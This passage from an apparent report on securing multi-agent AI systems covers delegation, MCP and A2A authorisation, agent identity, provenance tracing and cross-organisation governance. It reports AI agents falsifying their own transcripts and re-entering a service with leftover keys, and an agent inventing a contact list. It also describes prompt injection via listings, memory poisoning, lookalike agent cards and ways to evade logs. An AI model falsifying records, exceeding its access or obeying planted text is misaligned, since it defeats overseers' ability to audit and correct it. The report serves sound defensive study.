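The traveller wanted two nights near her conference. Suppose someone subverts the travel company's agent, and it then tells the booking agent to buy $280 of hotel gift vouchers. The request passes every check in the table because the signatures are valid, the amount is below every limit and the action is still a payment from her card.

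*SentinelAgent* (2026) attaches the purpose to each link, both as text and as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each link also contains a hash of the one before it, so an agent can't replace the traveller's original words undetected. A later party can compare the two purposes, but deciding whether "hotel vouchers" is a fair reading of "two nights near the conference" takes judgement. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that offers an identity service for agents, acknowledges that no service can check a request against a goal written in free-form prose.

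A permission is easier to check when its fields are exact. The traveller could sign one that names the city, the dates and the type of seller, and the payment service could then refuse a voucher shop. Google's Agent Payments Protocol goes further by tying the user's signed authorisation to the contents of the transaction, according to *Provable Authority*. Fixing more details in advance leaves a middle agent less to change, but it also means the traveller delegates less of the work.

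### When permission is withdrawn

If the traveller cancels her trip at 09:00 on Friday, all the signatures in the chain remain mathematically valid. A payment service that checked only signatures and dates would keep paying the booking agent until noon.

One remedy is to look up every link in a list of withdrawn permissions before each payment. *AGENTCAP*'s gateway makes such a check. If the traveller's link is on the list, everything derived from it should fail too. However, whoever keeps the list has to be reachable for every payment, and may learn when and where each agent spends money. The alternative is to issue tokens that last, say, ten minutes and stop renewing them after a cancellation, so that the cancellation takes effect within ten minutes. Neither remedy can recall a payment that has gone through or data that an agent has copied.

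Withdrawing permission is more complicated when several people have authorised the same agent. In VERA, a scheme described in the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), an agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of permission is still valid. This is sensible when two managers have each allowed an office agent to read a file, but a manager who withdraws permission may wrongly assume that the agent can no longer read it.

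### What MCP and A2A require

Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). For servers on the web that support it, the current rules, set out in the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), follow OAuth. When an agent's client contacts a server without a token, the server refuses and indicates which authorisation service to use. The user approves the request there, usually in a browser, and the client receives a token that it attaches to every later request.

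The server must reject any token issued for a different server. To call another service, it must obtain a separate token instead of passing on the user's. These rules make it harder to turn a server into a confused deputy. But they also split a chain of services into separate pairs, and don't require the second token to keep the limits of the first.

If a client's token for a server lacks a permission the client needs, MCP recommends requesting a new token that covers both that permission and those the client requested before. This avoids repeated approvals, but over a long task an agent may collect more authority than any single step requires.

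The July 2026 revision of MCP mainly clarifies how established OAuth practices apply, according to *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026). MCP had now tightened its rules at least four times, and *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) warns that older servers may not have kept up. An extension that became stable in June lets a company grant its employees access to MCP servers centrally. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026), a post on the protocol's own blog, lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta among the companies adopting it. The extension removes many consent prompts and the approval fatigue they cause, but it moves the decision from each employee to the company's administrators.

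A2A requires an agent to check a caller's permissions on every operation on a task. Since version 1.0, an agent that lacks authority for a step can pause and ask for it, and the request passes back up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. Pausing does not itself grant any authority. The current draft of the specification, as quoted by AGNTCY, does not specify what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. A2A requests also have no field that names the skill the caller wants, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the message text. A rule such as "may search but may not book" therefore has no named operation to apply to.

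### Testing A2A

Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, looked for weaknesses in the A2A 1.0 specification itself. They used language models to turn its text into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions. They then searched for attacks that would work even if every party followed every rule and switched on every optional protection, including signed cards, and confirmed 11. Experts who reviewed the method's findings by hand judged 73.3% of them valid.

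One of the 11 weaknesses affects the pause for authorisation. Each agent can identify only the agent that called it directly. When a request for a credential comes back up the chain, the traveller receives it from her own agent and can't tell which company's agent made it or why. A dishonest agent in the middle could keep the credential she supplies. Another weakness is that an agent's card gives outside parties no way to confirm the skills it claims, so an agent can attract confidential work it can't do. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that carries the original user's identity through the chain, and signed confirmations of skills from third parties. In their computer-checked models of three weaknesses, the proposed additions fixed each one.

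These findings concern what the specification permits. Companies can add their own protections, so the findings don't show how many working services are exposed. Lotfi and colleagues reported the two most serious weaknesses to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on the specification.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, attacked a running system instead. They adapted the A2A project's official sample code to travel, healthcare and finance, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to power the agents, and tried six kinds of attack. In one test, a model had to pick the genuine card from eleven agent cards, ten of them lookalikes. Averaged over several models, the failure rate was about 82%, only slightly better than the 91% expected from random guessing.

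The other five attacks, which included tying up the system with unfinished tasks and hiding harmful abilities behind a harmless-looking card, succeeded every time in all three settings. This suggests that the sample code had no relevant checks. Li and colleagues then repeated four of the five after adding NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a commercial-grade filter. The attack that made an agent fetch internal data still succeeded in 23% to 48% of attempts, and the other three succeeded in 66% to 94%.

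The tests used 2025 models, pre-1.0 versions of A2A, and demonstration code, so the rates would probably be lower for a carefully built service today. Signatures would help with the lookalikes if the client already knew the right company's key, but not with the hidden abilities, because the dishonest agent's card is authentic.

### Agent IDs and authenticated delegation

Researchers proposed identifiers for agents before either protocol existed. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues suggest giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as one chat session, much as every Boeing 747 has its own registration. Anyone who deals with that instance could look up information about it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains that an ordinary OAuth token can't link an agent's activity at one service to its activity at another, or link sub-agents to the agent that created them.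 IDs would make these links, and people responding to an incident could use them to find one harmful agent and stop it.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) focuses on linking an agent to the person it acts for. Its framework extends OAuth so that a service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular user, and that this user has granted the permission the agent needs. The credential can also state what the agent is unable to do. In one of the paper's examples, a text-only agent logs in to a patient portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a doctor, and the agent's diagnosis leaves out a video that it can't process. If the credential had stated this limit, the portal could have asked for a human review.

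Many agents still log in as their users. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent, so that a service can tell which of them acted. Two names are enough when a user delegates to one agent, but not when that agent delegates to another. *AI Identity* (2026) found in April that no widely deployed token format could carry a chain of delegation that others can verify.

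Several proposals try to fill that gap. Agentic JWT, named after a common format for signed tokens, ties each action to an authenticated intention. According to *HDP* (2026), this limits the authority a planted instruction can gain once it reaches the point of action. *HDP*'s own scheme starts with a human's authorisation and adds a signed entry at each handoff, but it only provides a record, and another system has to enforce the limits. *AIP* (2026) uses a short token for a single tool call and a longer, chained one for several handoffs. It describes Agentic JWT as an early draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, so services can't yet count on agents supporting any of these schemes. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to know whether identity frameworks for agents would work at scale.

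### A valid signature on a harmful message

Suppose the booking agent runs approved software, its company is reputable, and the chain of authority back to the traveller is complete. The agent then reads a hotel listing that contains a planted instruction to choose the most expensive room. It follows the instruction and signs a request for $299, which the payment service correctly approves.

The signature shows who sent the request but not why, as with the finance agent's valid credential in the earlier invoice example. Identity checks keep out impostors, but a subverted agent passes them because it is the genuine agent, with its keys and permissions intact. These checks can even increase the risk if other agents skip their own checks because the sender is verified.

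The chain still helps here. The traveller loses at most $300 to the booking agent, whatever the listing contains. She can also find out which company's agent spent the money, which gives that company a reason to protect its agents better. Both benefits depend on narrow limits, so an agent with an unlimited card offers her very little protection even if it is perfectly authenticated.

### Should every agent have an ID?

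An ID that works everywhere would let a hotel, a clinic and a bank discover that the same agent had visited all three and assemble a record of its user's activities. This privacy risk arises because IDs link activity across services, which is also why they are useful in an incident. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could steal IDs or use them to single out agents and their users.

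Part of the answer is to reveal less. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that an identifier can indicate only that some AI agent took part, with further details visible only to the parties that need them. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for a person's work and private life. Chan and colleagues consider IDs most justified where an agent could have a large effect, such as when it moves money or contacts people, so ordinary browsing would not need one. These measures reduce how much is exposed, but someone must still be able to link an ID to a responsible person after serious harm, and that party holds the sensitive record.

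Universal IDs would also give power to whoever issues them. If every service demanded one, an issuer could shut out a small developer by refusing to give it an ID, and a break-in at one issuer could compromise many agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) prefers identifiers that anyone can generate cryptographically, without a central provider. AGNTCY likewise accepts self-issued identities alongside those from companies such as Microsoft and Okta.

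This removes the technical need for a central issuer, but services still have to decide whose claims to trust, and they may settle on a few large companies anyway. Attestation similarly relies on a handful of chip makers. Self-issued identifiers are also nearly free, so one person can create thousands. A hotel that only wants to be paid can accept such an identifier along with a valid payment permission. A review site that wants one account per person has to rely on someone who checks that the people behind the agents are real and distinct.

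## Can an agent's action be traced to what caused it?

Suppose the traveller's agent pays $280 for her hotel room, but the money goes to a stranger's bank account. The signed chain of authority shows which agent sent the payment and who allowed it to spend, but not where the agent got the account number. To find that out, an investigator needs a record of what the agent read, wrote and did, and a way to work out which of those things affected the payment.

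### From a log to a graph

A log lists events in order. Here it might show that the agent read a web page in March and saved a note about it. In June, a sub-agent opened the note and the hotel's invoice and wrote a summary, and the main agent then paid. The order alone doesn't show which events led to the payment. The agents may have read forty other things along the way, and the account number need not have come from the last thing they read before paying.

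A provenance graph adds the connections between items. Wang and colleagues use two kinds of item: things with content (such as a page, a note or a tool's output) and events (such as a tool call or a write to memory). One line of a log often contains both, such as a call and its result, so converting a log to a graph means splitting such lines. Each connection has one of nine labels. None of the labels is for time order, because one item can come before another without affecting it.

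Read backwards from the payment, the main path in this graph is:

payment → sub-agent's summary → stored note → web page

The traveller's request and the hotel's invoice are also in the graph. The invoice gives the hotel's real account number, which the sub-agent ignored.

| Link | Kind of link | How an investigator can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The payment call used the summary | Procedural | Read it from the log |
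| The summary derives from the note, and the note from the web page | Derivation | Compare the texts |
| The choice of account depended on the note | Causal | Run the task again without the note |
| The traveller's request supports paying the hotel $280 | Support | Judge whether the request justifies the payment |
| The invoice contradicts the note | Contradiction | Compare what the two texts claim |

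Only the procedural link can be read directly from the log. The other links require a comparison, a judgment or an experiment, so a single accuracy figure for a whole graph would mix reliable facts with opinions.

### Influence without support

The note caused the agent to pay the wrong account, but it was not a good reason to do so. The agent's action was unaffected by the invoice, which was a good reason to pay the right account. An auditor checking whether the payment was justified needs the links that record support and contradiction, while an engineer trying to prevent a repeat needs the causal links.

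Confusing what triggers an action with what supports it can also make a test misleading. In Wang and colleagues' terms, a poisoned memory entry triggers an action without supporting it. Suppose a developer tests a defence against poisoned memory by checking whether the agent still answers ordinary questions correctly. If the poisoned entries affect only a few rare questions, the score may be almost the same whether or not the defence works. To test the defence, the developer has to measure whether the entries still influence actions.

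The agent's own explanation is the weakest evidence for a link between an action and its cause. A model can cite a page it didn't use, or act on a note it never mentions. Wang and colleagues therefore want a graph to mark each link as recorded by the software, inferred later, or only declared by the agent. By that standard, a claim that one agent was responsible for a loss is always an inference, because a log can show that the agent sent a message but not that the outcome would have been different without it.

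### Removing one item and running the task again

The graph can directly show facts such as which texts went into the summary and which other tasks opened the note, but it can't establish that the payment would have reached the hotel without the note. Yang and colleagues therefore want researchers to test a claimed path by replaying the run under controlled conditions or removing parts of it.

Because a model's output varies, one rerun proves little. If the money went to the wrong account in 18 of 20 reruns with the note and in one of 20 without it, that would be strong evidence that the note mattered. But if the sub-agent had also opened the original web page in June, removing either the note or the page alone might change nothing, since both contain the same account number. The investigator would have to remove both to see the effect.

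Such tests soon require many reruns. With 40 candidate items and 20 reruns per test, an investigator needs 800 reruns to test the items one at a time and 15,600 to test every pair. The investigator can use the graph to exclude items with no path to the payment, provided that the log is complete enough to show all the paths.

A rerun also needs the same model, the original tool results, and a stand-in for the payment service so that no real money moves. The model and tool results may no longer exist. After the July incident, for example, OpenAI deactivated the model that most of the agents had used.

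Wang and colleagues recommend that companies with a limited budget keep an ordinary record of each step and spend the money saved on replay tools and a consistent procedure for judging support. They argue that recording every word a model processes is expensive and still can't show what would have happened under different conditions. Some research systems already automate part of this work. AgenTracer, which they include in their survey, replays runs with changes and inserts deliberate faults to identify which agent and step caused a failure.

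### Why ordinary taint tracking breaks

Security engineers have long used taint tracking to follow untrusted data through a program. The tracker marks the data when it arrives, and anything copied or computed from it inherits the mark. If marked data reaches a sensitive operation, the tracker raises an alarm. TaintDroid (2010) used this method to follow private data through phone apps. Taint tracking works because a conventional program moves values between known places in memory by fixed rules.

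A language model breaks this method in two ways. It can paraphrase a text, keeping the meaning but almost none of the wording, as when a page's "guests arriving after nine must prepay in full" becomes "late arrivals pay everything upfront" in a summary. A text can also affect a choice without appearing in the result. If a page claims that the hotel accepts only bank transfers, the agent may use the transfer tool instead of the card, and the transfer need not contain anything from the page. A tracker can identify the line of code where ordinary software chooses between two options, but a model's choice happens somewhere in a calculation over billions of numbers.

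*Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model mixes its inputs so thoroughly that no label can survive inside it. Giving the output the most restrictive label in the model's context can still block risky actions during a run, but it does little to help find an action's cause, because everything the agent read remains a possible cause.

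### How NeuroTaint looks for hidden influence

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines records of finished runs and builds a graph connecting untrusted sources to sensitive actions, such as sending an email. It also saves source labels with each memory entry, so it can, for example, connect a note from March to a payment in June.

For each sensitive action, NeuroTaint first looks for the source text in what the agent sent to the tool. It checks for exact copies and overlapping wording, then for similar meaning. To compare meanings, it uses a small model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that mean similar things. It also compares long documents passage by passage, since it could otherwise miss one relevant paragraph among many irrelevant ones.

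If these checks find nothing, NeuroTaint tests whether the source text influenced the agent's choice. It replaces that text in the agent's history with a neutral placeholder and prompts a language model to predict whether the agent would still have taken the same action. This takes less computation than rerunning the agent with the altered history, but it is weaker evidence.

Cai and colleagues found no existing benchmark that labels such flows, so they built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios based on 20 real agent frameworks. Half are designed so that untrusted content reaches or influences a sensitive action. The other half are not, though they may still contain both a source of untrusted content and a sensitive action. The researchers compared NeuroTaint with Fides, giving both tools the same list of sources and sensitive actions. They ran each scenario five times, with agents using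 GPT-4.1 mini, and counted a detection if the tool raised an alarm in at least three runs.

| What the scenario contains | Scenarios | NeuroTaint alarms | Fides alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or partial copying | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Reworded text, including text reused in later sessions | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| A short relevant passage in a long document | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Influence on a choice only | 40 | 37 | 17 |
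| No flow (any alarm is false) | 200 | 16 | 106 |

NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. Fides found 54%, and about half of its alarms were correct. Most of NeuroTaint's misses involved text that had been reworded several times or stored in memory. Most of its false alarms occurred when the agent's output was on the same topic as the source, or when the model could have known the information anyway.

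The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fides, whose purpose is to block risky actions. It treats any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as a danger, and this caution counts as a false alarm on TaintBench. Fides also raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Those misses may be due to how it connected to the frameworks more than to its method. On two older benchmarks, where systems judge only whether an action was unsafe, the two systems scored almost the same. The same researchers designed NeuroTaint and TaintBench, although they fixed the scenarios and labels before comparing the systems.

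Results with stronger agents are hard to interpret. NeuroTaint's detection rate fell to 54.7% when the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The scenario labels describe what each scenario was designed to produce, not what happened in a particular run. If a model ignores the planted text, the detection rate therefore falls even though there was nothing to detect. The published figures don't separate these cases from real misses.

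NeuroTaint also raised false alarms in 8% of the scenarios without a flow, so running it continuously on a busy system would produce many false leads. It is better suited to investigating a known bad payment, where a short list of likely sources is useful even if one of them had no part in it.

### Finding everything that a bad component touched

An investigator who knows that the web page was false can also follow the graph forwards to look for every note, summary and payment that came from it. Similarly, if a company knew which model version, tools, memory entries and sub-agents each of an agent's results relied on, it could withdraw the results that relied on a faulty one.

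The precision of the recall depends on what the company recorded. Suppose the shared hotel database returned wrong prices for one afternoon, in a week when the travel company's agents made 10,000 bookings. If the company knows only that all its agents can use the database, it has to check every booking. A record of which tools each run called, and when, might reduce the number to 600. A graph that traces the wrong prices to specific bookings might reduce it to 90. But if an agent saved a wrong price to memory and reused it the next day, and the graph lacks that link, the recall will miss the later booking.

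Software companies already keep bills of materials, which list the components in their products. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a version for agents that would also cover model weights, training data, standing instructions, MCP servers and the initial contents of memory. It warns that a version number can't fully describe a model's behaviour. The proposal is a concept, with no working tool or agreed standard.

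Existing tools record few of the links that a recall would need. *AgentFlow* (2026) compared several on a set of agent programs. One listed 971 components and no links between them, and another listed 141 components and 22 links, mostly between an agent and its model. *AgentFlow*'s own system finds more links by analysing the program's code. That analysis shows which components an agent could use, but a recall also requires knowing which ones it did use on a given day.

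*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) therefore suggests that each run have its own list of skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads for particular kinds of work. The list would give each skill's version and note whether the agent had it available, selected it or left it out. If a skill later proved faulty, the company could find the runs that had used it without suspecting every run that merely had access to it.

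*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent-BOM, a system that combines the list of components with the record of events in a two-layer graph. One layer contains lasting components such as models, tools and memory. The other contains what happened in a run, including the agent's goals, decisions and actions. An audit finds where a suspicious item entered, traces it back to its source and forward to its effects, and then checks whether each step on the path was permitted. The researchers built Agent-BOM into OpenClaw, a real agent program, and report that it reconstructed the attacks in four staged scenarios, including one with poisoned memory that carried over between sessions and one in which an attack spread through several agents. These results show that the approach can work, but four scenarios are too few to estimate how often it would miss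 a link.

The longer a path is, the less likely a tracker is to recover all of it. If a tracker finds 95% of links and its misses are independent, it recovers a complete path of four links about 81% of the time.

### Where the records stop

The payment in this example stayed within one set of agents, but the earlier booking ran through several organisations. The traveller's records of that booking end with the travel company's offer, and the database operator may be the only one who knows who changed the listing the offer was based on.

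Ko and colleagues explain why these records are hard to join. Each organisation keeps its own logs, with its own tools and deletion rules. Privacy law and contracts may prevent organisations from sharing whole logs. If one company's agent passes on false information, the company that acts on it may see only a normal message from a trusted partner. The paper describes the problem but doesn't measure how often it causes investigations to fail.

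If all three organisations stored the same transaction number with their part of the booking, an investigator could ask each for a few entries instead of a full log. The organisations would still have to keep the entries long enough, agree to release them and be honest about what they contain.

### Can anyone trust the record?

During the July incident, some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts, so a log that an agent can edit is weak evidence about that agent. The simplest remedy is to have the log written by separate software that the agent can't alter.

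That protects the log from the agent but not from the company that runs it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an outsider still has to trust the operator if the log stays within the operator's own systems. Cryptography can reduce this dependence. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), each entry contains a hash, or fingerprint, that also covers the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

Here *H* is the hash function, *i* is the entry's number and *eᵢ* is its content. If someone changes entry 50, its hash changes and no longer matches the one that entry 51 used. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

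An operator with full control could get around this by rewriting entry 50 and recalculating all the later hashes, so that the new chain is consistent. To make such a rewrite detectable, the operator can regularly deposit the latest hash with an outside party, such as a timestamping service or a public blockchain. The rewritten chain would then no longer match the deposited hash. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a security system for robots, explains that the time between deposits determines how much recent history someone could change or delete unnoticed. It suggests a deposit after every privileged action where the risk is high.

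None of these methods can reveal an event that never entered the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system that uses both hash chains and a blockchain, explicitly does not aim for completeness. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this gap is unavoidable. An agent might make two approved payments in a week, or it might make the same two plus an unapproved third that it leaves out of its log. The log is identical in both cases and all its signatures are valid, so no test that uses only the log can tell the two cases apart.

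An agent's action can be traced through a second record kept by someone the agent and its operators don't control, such as a bank. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which the log kept by an agent's own software contained 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the server that issues permissions had no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim, though proof would require evidence about every email. The mail system also shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log lists only three. The agent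 may have bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The auditor can't tell which from these records, so Zhao recommends reporting that and naming the missing record.

Protection against tampering also does not make the graph correct. An investigator who wrongly concludes that the note supported the payment can sign that conclusion, and the signature will be valid. Wang and colleagues warn against treating a protected record as a correct one.

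Detailed records also create a privacy problem, because they can contain passwords, medical details and private messages. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their fingerprints, so an auditor can still verify the chain. However, nobody can then read the erased text, compare it with a later summary or use it in a replay.

### What current systems and tests leave out

Wang and colleagues identify three gaps in the 71 works they reviewed. Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as checking claims, blocking unsafe actions and repairing damage. No benchmark in their 25-entry catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence and tool results through memory to the final action and its repair. And few systems are described as protecting their records against tampering. The researchers found these works by following citations from 15 starting points,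 so they may have missed some. Several of the tamper-evident designs described above appeared after the survey, which narrows the last gap in published research but doesn't show that companies use them.

Yang and colleagues found a similar shortage in the 44 evaluations they audited. Twenty recorded full execution traces, but only one, Agent-BOM, provided an explicit dependency graph. Researchers need such a graph to show how an attack spread or which agent was responsible, but not to measure whether it succeeded.

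One obstacle is that researchers don't agree on what a correct graph looks like. For example, they may disagree about whether a page the agent read but didn't need counts as a dependency. Wang and colleagues suggest scoring each link separately and giving less weight to those that annotators dispute, or accepting any of several reasonable graphs. Completeness is even harder to measure, because a missing event leaves no record to count. A researcher would have to run agents in a test system that records everything, then check how much of it the ordinary log captured.

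### Stopping the source does not repair the damage

Even if the owner of the false web page takes it down, the note in the agent's memory still contains the wrong account number, and the agent will use that number for the next booking. Deleting the note doesn't delete the summary that the sub-agent made from it, which other agents may have copied. Yang and colleagues describe the general problem as "containment is not recovery". The effects of a harmful text can persist in memories and documents, in permissions that one agent passed to another, and in new agents that inherited any of these.

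Each of these needs its own repair. The company has to find the copies of the note, cancel any permissions that agents granted because of it, and try to get the money back. It may also have to reopen decisions. If several agents had voted to add the stranger's account to a list of approved payees, the account would stay on the list even after the web page was removed. The agents would need to vote again without the false evidence. Finally, someone has to check that the system is safe again, for example by rerunning the tasks that went wrong.

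Restoring everything from a backup is simpler, but going back to the day before the agent read the page would erase three months of legitimate notes, and it would not reverse a payment. With a provenance graph, an operator can remove only the affected items, but any copy the graph missed stays in use. Backups also need protection. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can target the saved state from which an agent restarts.

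Little is known about how well any of this works. No benchmark in Wang and colleagues' catalogue measures how well an agent system repairs itself after an attack, and Yang and colleagues found that researchers had tested recovery less directly than prevention and containment. A useful test would plant a false entry, let it spread, have the system clean up, and count the surviving copies, the permissions still in force and the good data lost. What survives matters because it can be reused, as in the July incident, when keys and code that some agents had left in storage later let other agents back into OpenAI's download service.

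## Who can act when agents belong to different organisations?

Only those who control the affected systems can repair the damage from a false record. Reid and colleagues therefore sort deployments into three tiers by the weakest governance shared by any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents but accept shared rules, which they negotiate or take from a platform such as an online marketplace. In open environments, agents interact without shared rules, although some of their owners may follow the same voluntary standards.

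A company can be wrong about its tier. For example, when a traveller sends her own agent to a booking site built for human customers, the system includes an agent that the travel company doesn't control, though the company may still believe it governs every agent involved. The system can then fail in ways the company never tested.

### One false account number in three tiers

Suppose someone replaces a hotel's bank account number in a shared database, and booking agents start paying a stranger. The table applies the three tiers to this case.

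| | One owner | Several owners with shared rules | No common rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database | Belongs to the travel company, like all the agents | Belongs to a marketplace that a dozen travel companies use | Is a public directory that anyone's agent can read and edit |
| Who can detect the error | The company, from its own payments and the hotel's complaint | The company that gets the complaint, or the marketplace if members share payment data | Anyone who happens to check, but nobody sees all the payments |
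| Who can stop the payments | The company | The marketplace can freeze the entry, and each company can stop its own agents | The directory's host can correct the entry, and each owner can stop their own agents |
| Who can repair the damage | The company, except for money that has left | Each company cleans its own records and claims refunds under the shared rules | Each victim separately |

A single owner has nearly all the authority it needs, but someone still has to notice the problem and use that authority. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment whose operator gives agents from several developers a shared workspace. According to Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that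 the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it. A label showing who had created the file, and from what, would have exposed the mistake.

To measure approval fatigue, Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known errors into the requests that people review and counting how many they catch.

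When several companies share the database, each sees only its own payments. Pooling data can help without exposing customers. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer records. Companies can agree in advance to report incidents to one another, keep a common log and follow a joint plan after a leak. Each company can sign its part of the log, which commits it to its account of events.

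Repair is harder because one company can't undo what another has already acted on. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then notices the mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start of the negotiation, so it closes the deal for more than $10,000. The buyer has full control of its own agent, but its only practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period in the shared rules would have let the buyer cancel.

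Without common rules, the directory's host can correct the account number but can't find out which agents copied the old one. Reid and colleagues find that no single operator could halt a failure spreading through several registries and marketplaces. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that pause trading, and computer emergency teams coordinate responses to attacks. Nobody has brought the operators together to build an equivalent for agents, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted other people's business.

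Banning the culprit may not work either. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each. Another group counted 506 attempted prompt injections there in 72 hours. The site also let anyone edit existing posts without logging in, so a post could become malicious after someone had checked it.

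An owner who still wants to use agents in such places can limit them to narrow tasks, or have them deal only through infrastructure the owner trusts. One task can then span two tiers. The traveller's agent could find a hotel in an open directory but pay through a system with rules, such as Mastercard's Agent Pay, so that she has somewhere to take a dispute. Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made a purchase.

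### What official bodies have issued

Governments could provide some of the missing coordination, but most of what they have published on agents so far is advice or preparation for advice.

NIST, the US standards agency, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative helps industry develop standards, supports open-source protocols for agents, and funds or conducts research on agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST also asked the public for information on securing agents and announced listening sessions on barriers to AI adoption, including in finance. These steps collect evidence and build agreement but impose no duties on companies.

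NIST's planned "control overlays" are more specific. Each overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists single agents and multi-agent systems among the proposed cases. NIST published the concept paper in August 2025, and in February 2026 it was still taking comments on an outline for a different case, predictive AI. Federal agencies have to apply the underlying catalogue to their own systems, so a finished overlay could in practice bind them and some of their suppliers, though other companies could ignore it.

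Singapore published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Reid and colleagues draw on it for several measures, such as managing agents within a company's existing identity system, tagging data with its origin as agents pass it on, and mapping which data crosses borders. Australia's cyber security agency offers advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian government paid for the work by Reid and colleagues, which identifies gaps for policymakers but deliberately makes no policy recommendations.

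In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised constraining an agent's actions whatever the model outputs. The UK AI Security Institute has contributed measurements more than rules. Reid and colleagues cite its finding that the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. An agent that picks a tool from a public directory is therefore increasingly likely to pick one that another agent wrote, perhaps without human review.

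None of this advice binds an ordinary private company by itself, but a contract can make it binding. A marketplace could require its members to follow an overlay or the Singapore framework, and suspend any that didn't. In an open environment, no one has the standing to impose such a condition.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

A company that wants to follow good security advice also has to choose among frameworks. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response in March to NIST's request for information, compared 16 of them.

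The researchers first wrote a technical description of multi-agent systems in 86 chapters. They then had a generative model search it for threats and explain how each differed from the known risks of a single model. A professional with an Nvidia certification in agentic AI reviewed the roughly 1,700 candidates this produced, and the researchers organised the results into 193 main threats in nine categories. In one of the catalogue's entries, agents all log in to a shared database with the same key, so nobody can tell from the log which agent wrote a false record. Finally, the researchers scored, on a three-point scale, how well each framework covered each threat.

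The frameworks covered non-determinism worst, with an average score of 1.231. This category concerns the difficulty of testing agents that behave differently from one run to the next. Data leakage was the next worst, at 1.340. Nguyen and colleagues had expected an average of at least 2. Five threats were not covered by any framework. The Agentic Security Initiative from OWASP, a security non-profit, had the best overall coverage, at 65.3%. It also led on advice for the design stage, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office led on development and operation.

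OWASP's score of 65.3% probably overstates its coverage. According to the study, no framework covers a majority of any category, which seems inconsistent with such a high total. If the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is a share of the maximum score, 65.3% corresponds to an average of 1.96. A framework that addressed nothing would still score 33%, and OWASP's would be slightly less than halfway up the scale.

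The threat list has weaknesses too. A model generated it, one person carried out the first review, and the final phase, a literature search on each threat, was still under way. Counting threats also favours breadth, so a framework that mentions 100 minor problems could outscore one that prevents the five that cause most losses. Written recommendations also protect only those who follow them.

Independent scoring could at least show whether other people would give the same marks. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, checked this for severity ratings that one person had given to each threat. Eight others applied the same criteria to 25 of the threats, each rating 15, and their answers led to the same severity band in 111 of 120 cases. That is good evidence that the criteria are clear, though people can agree on a severity that is wrong.

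A company can use Nguyen and colleagues' comparison as a checklist of topics that its chosen framework may omit, but not to determine which framework would leave it safest.

### Who has to report a failure?

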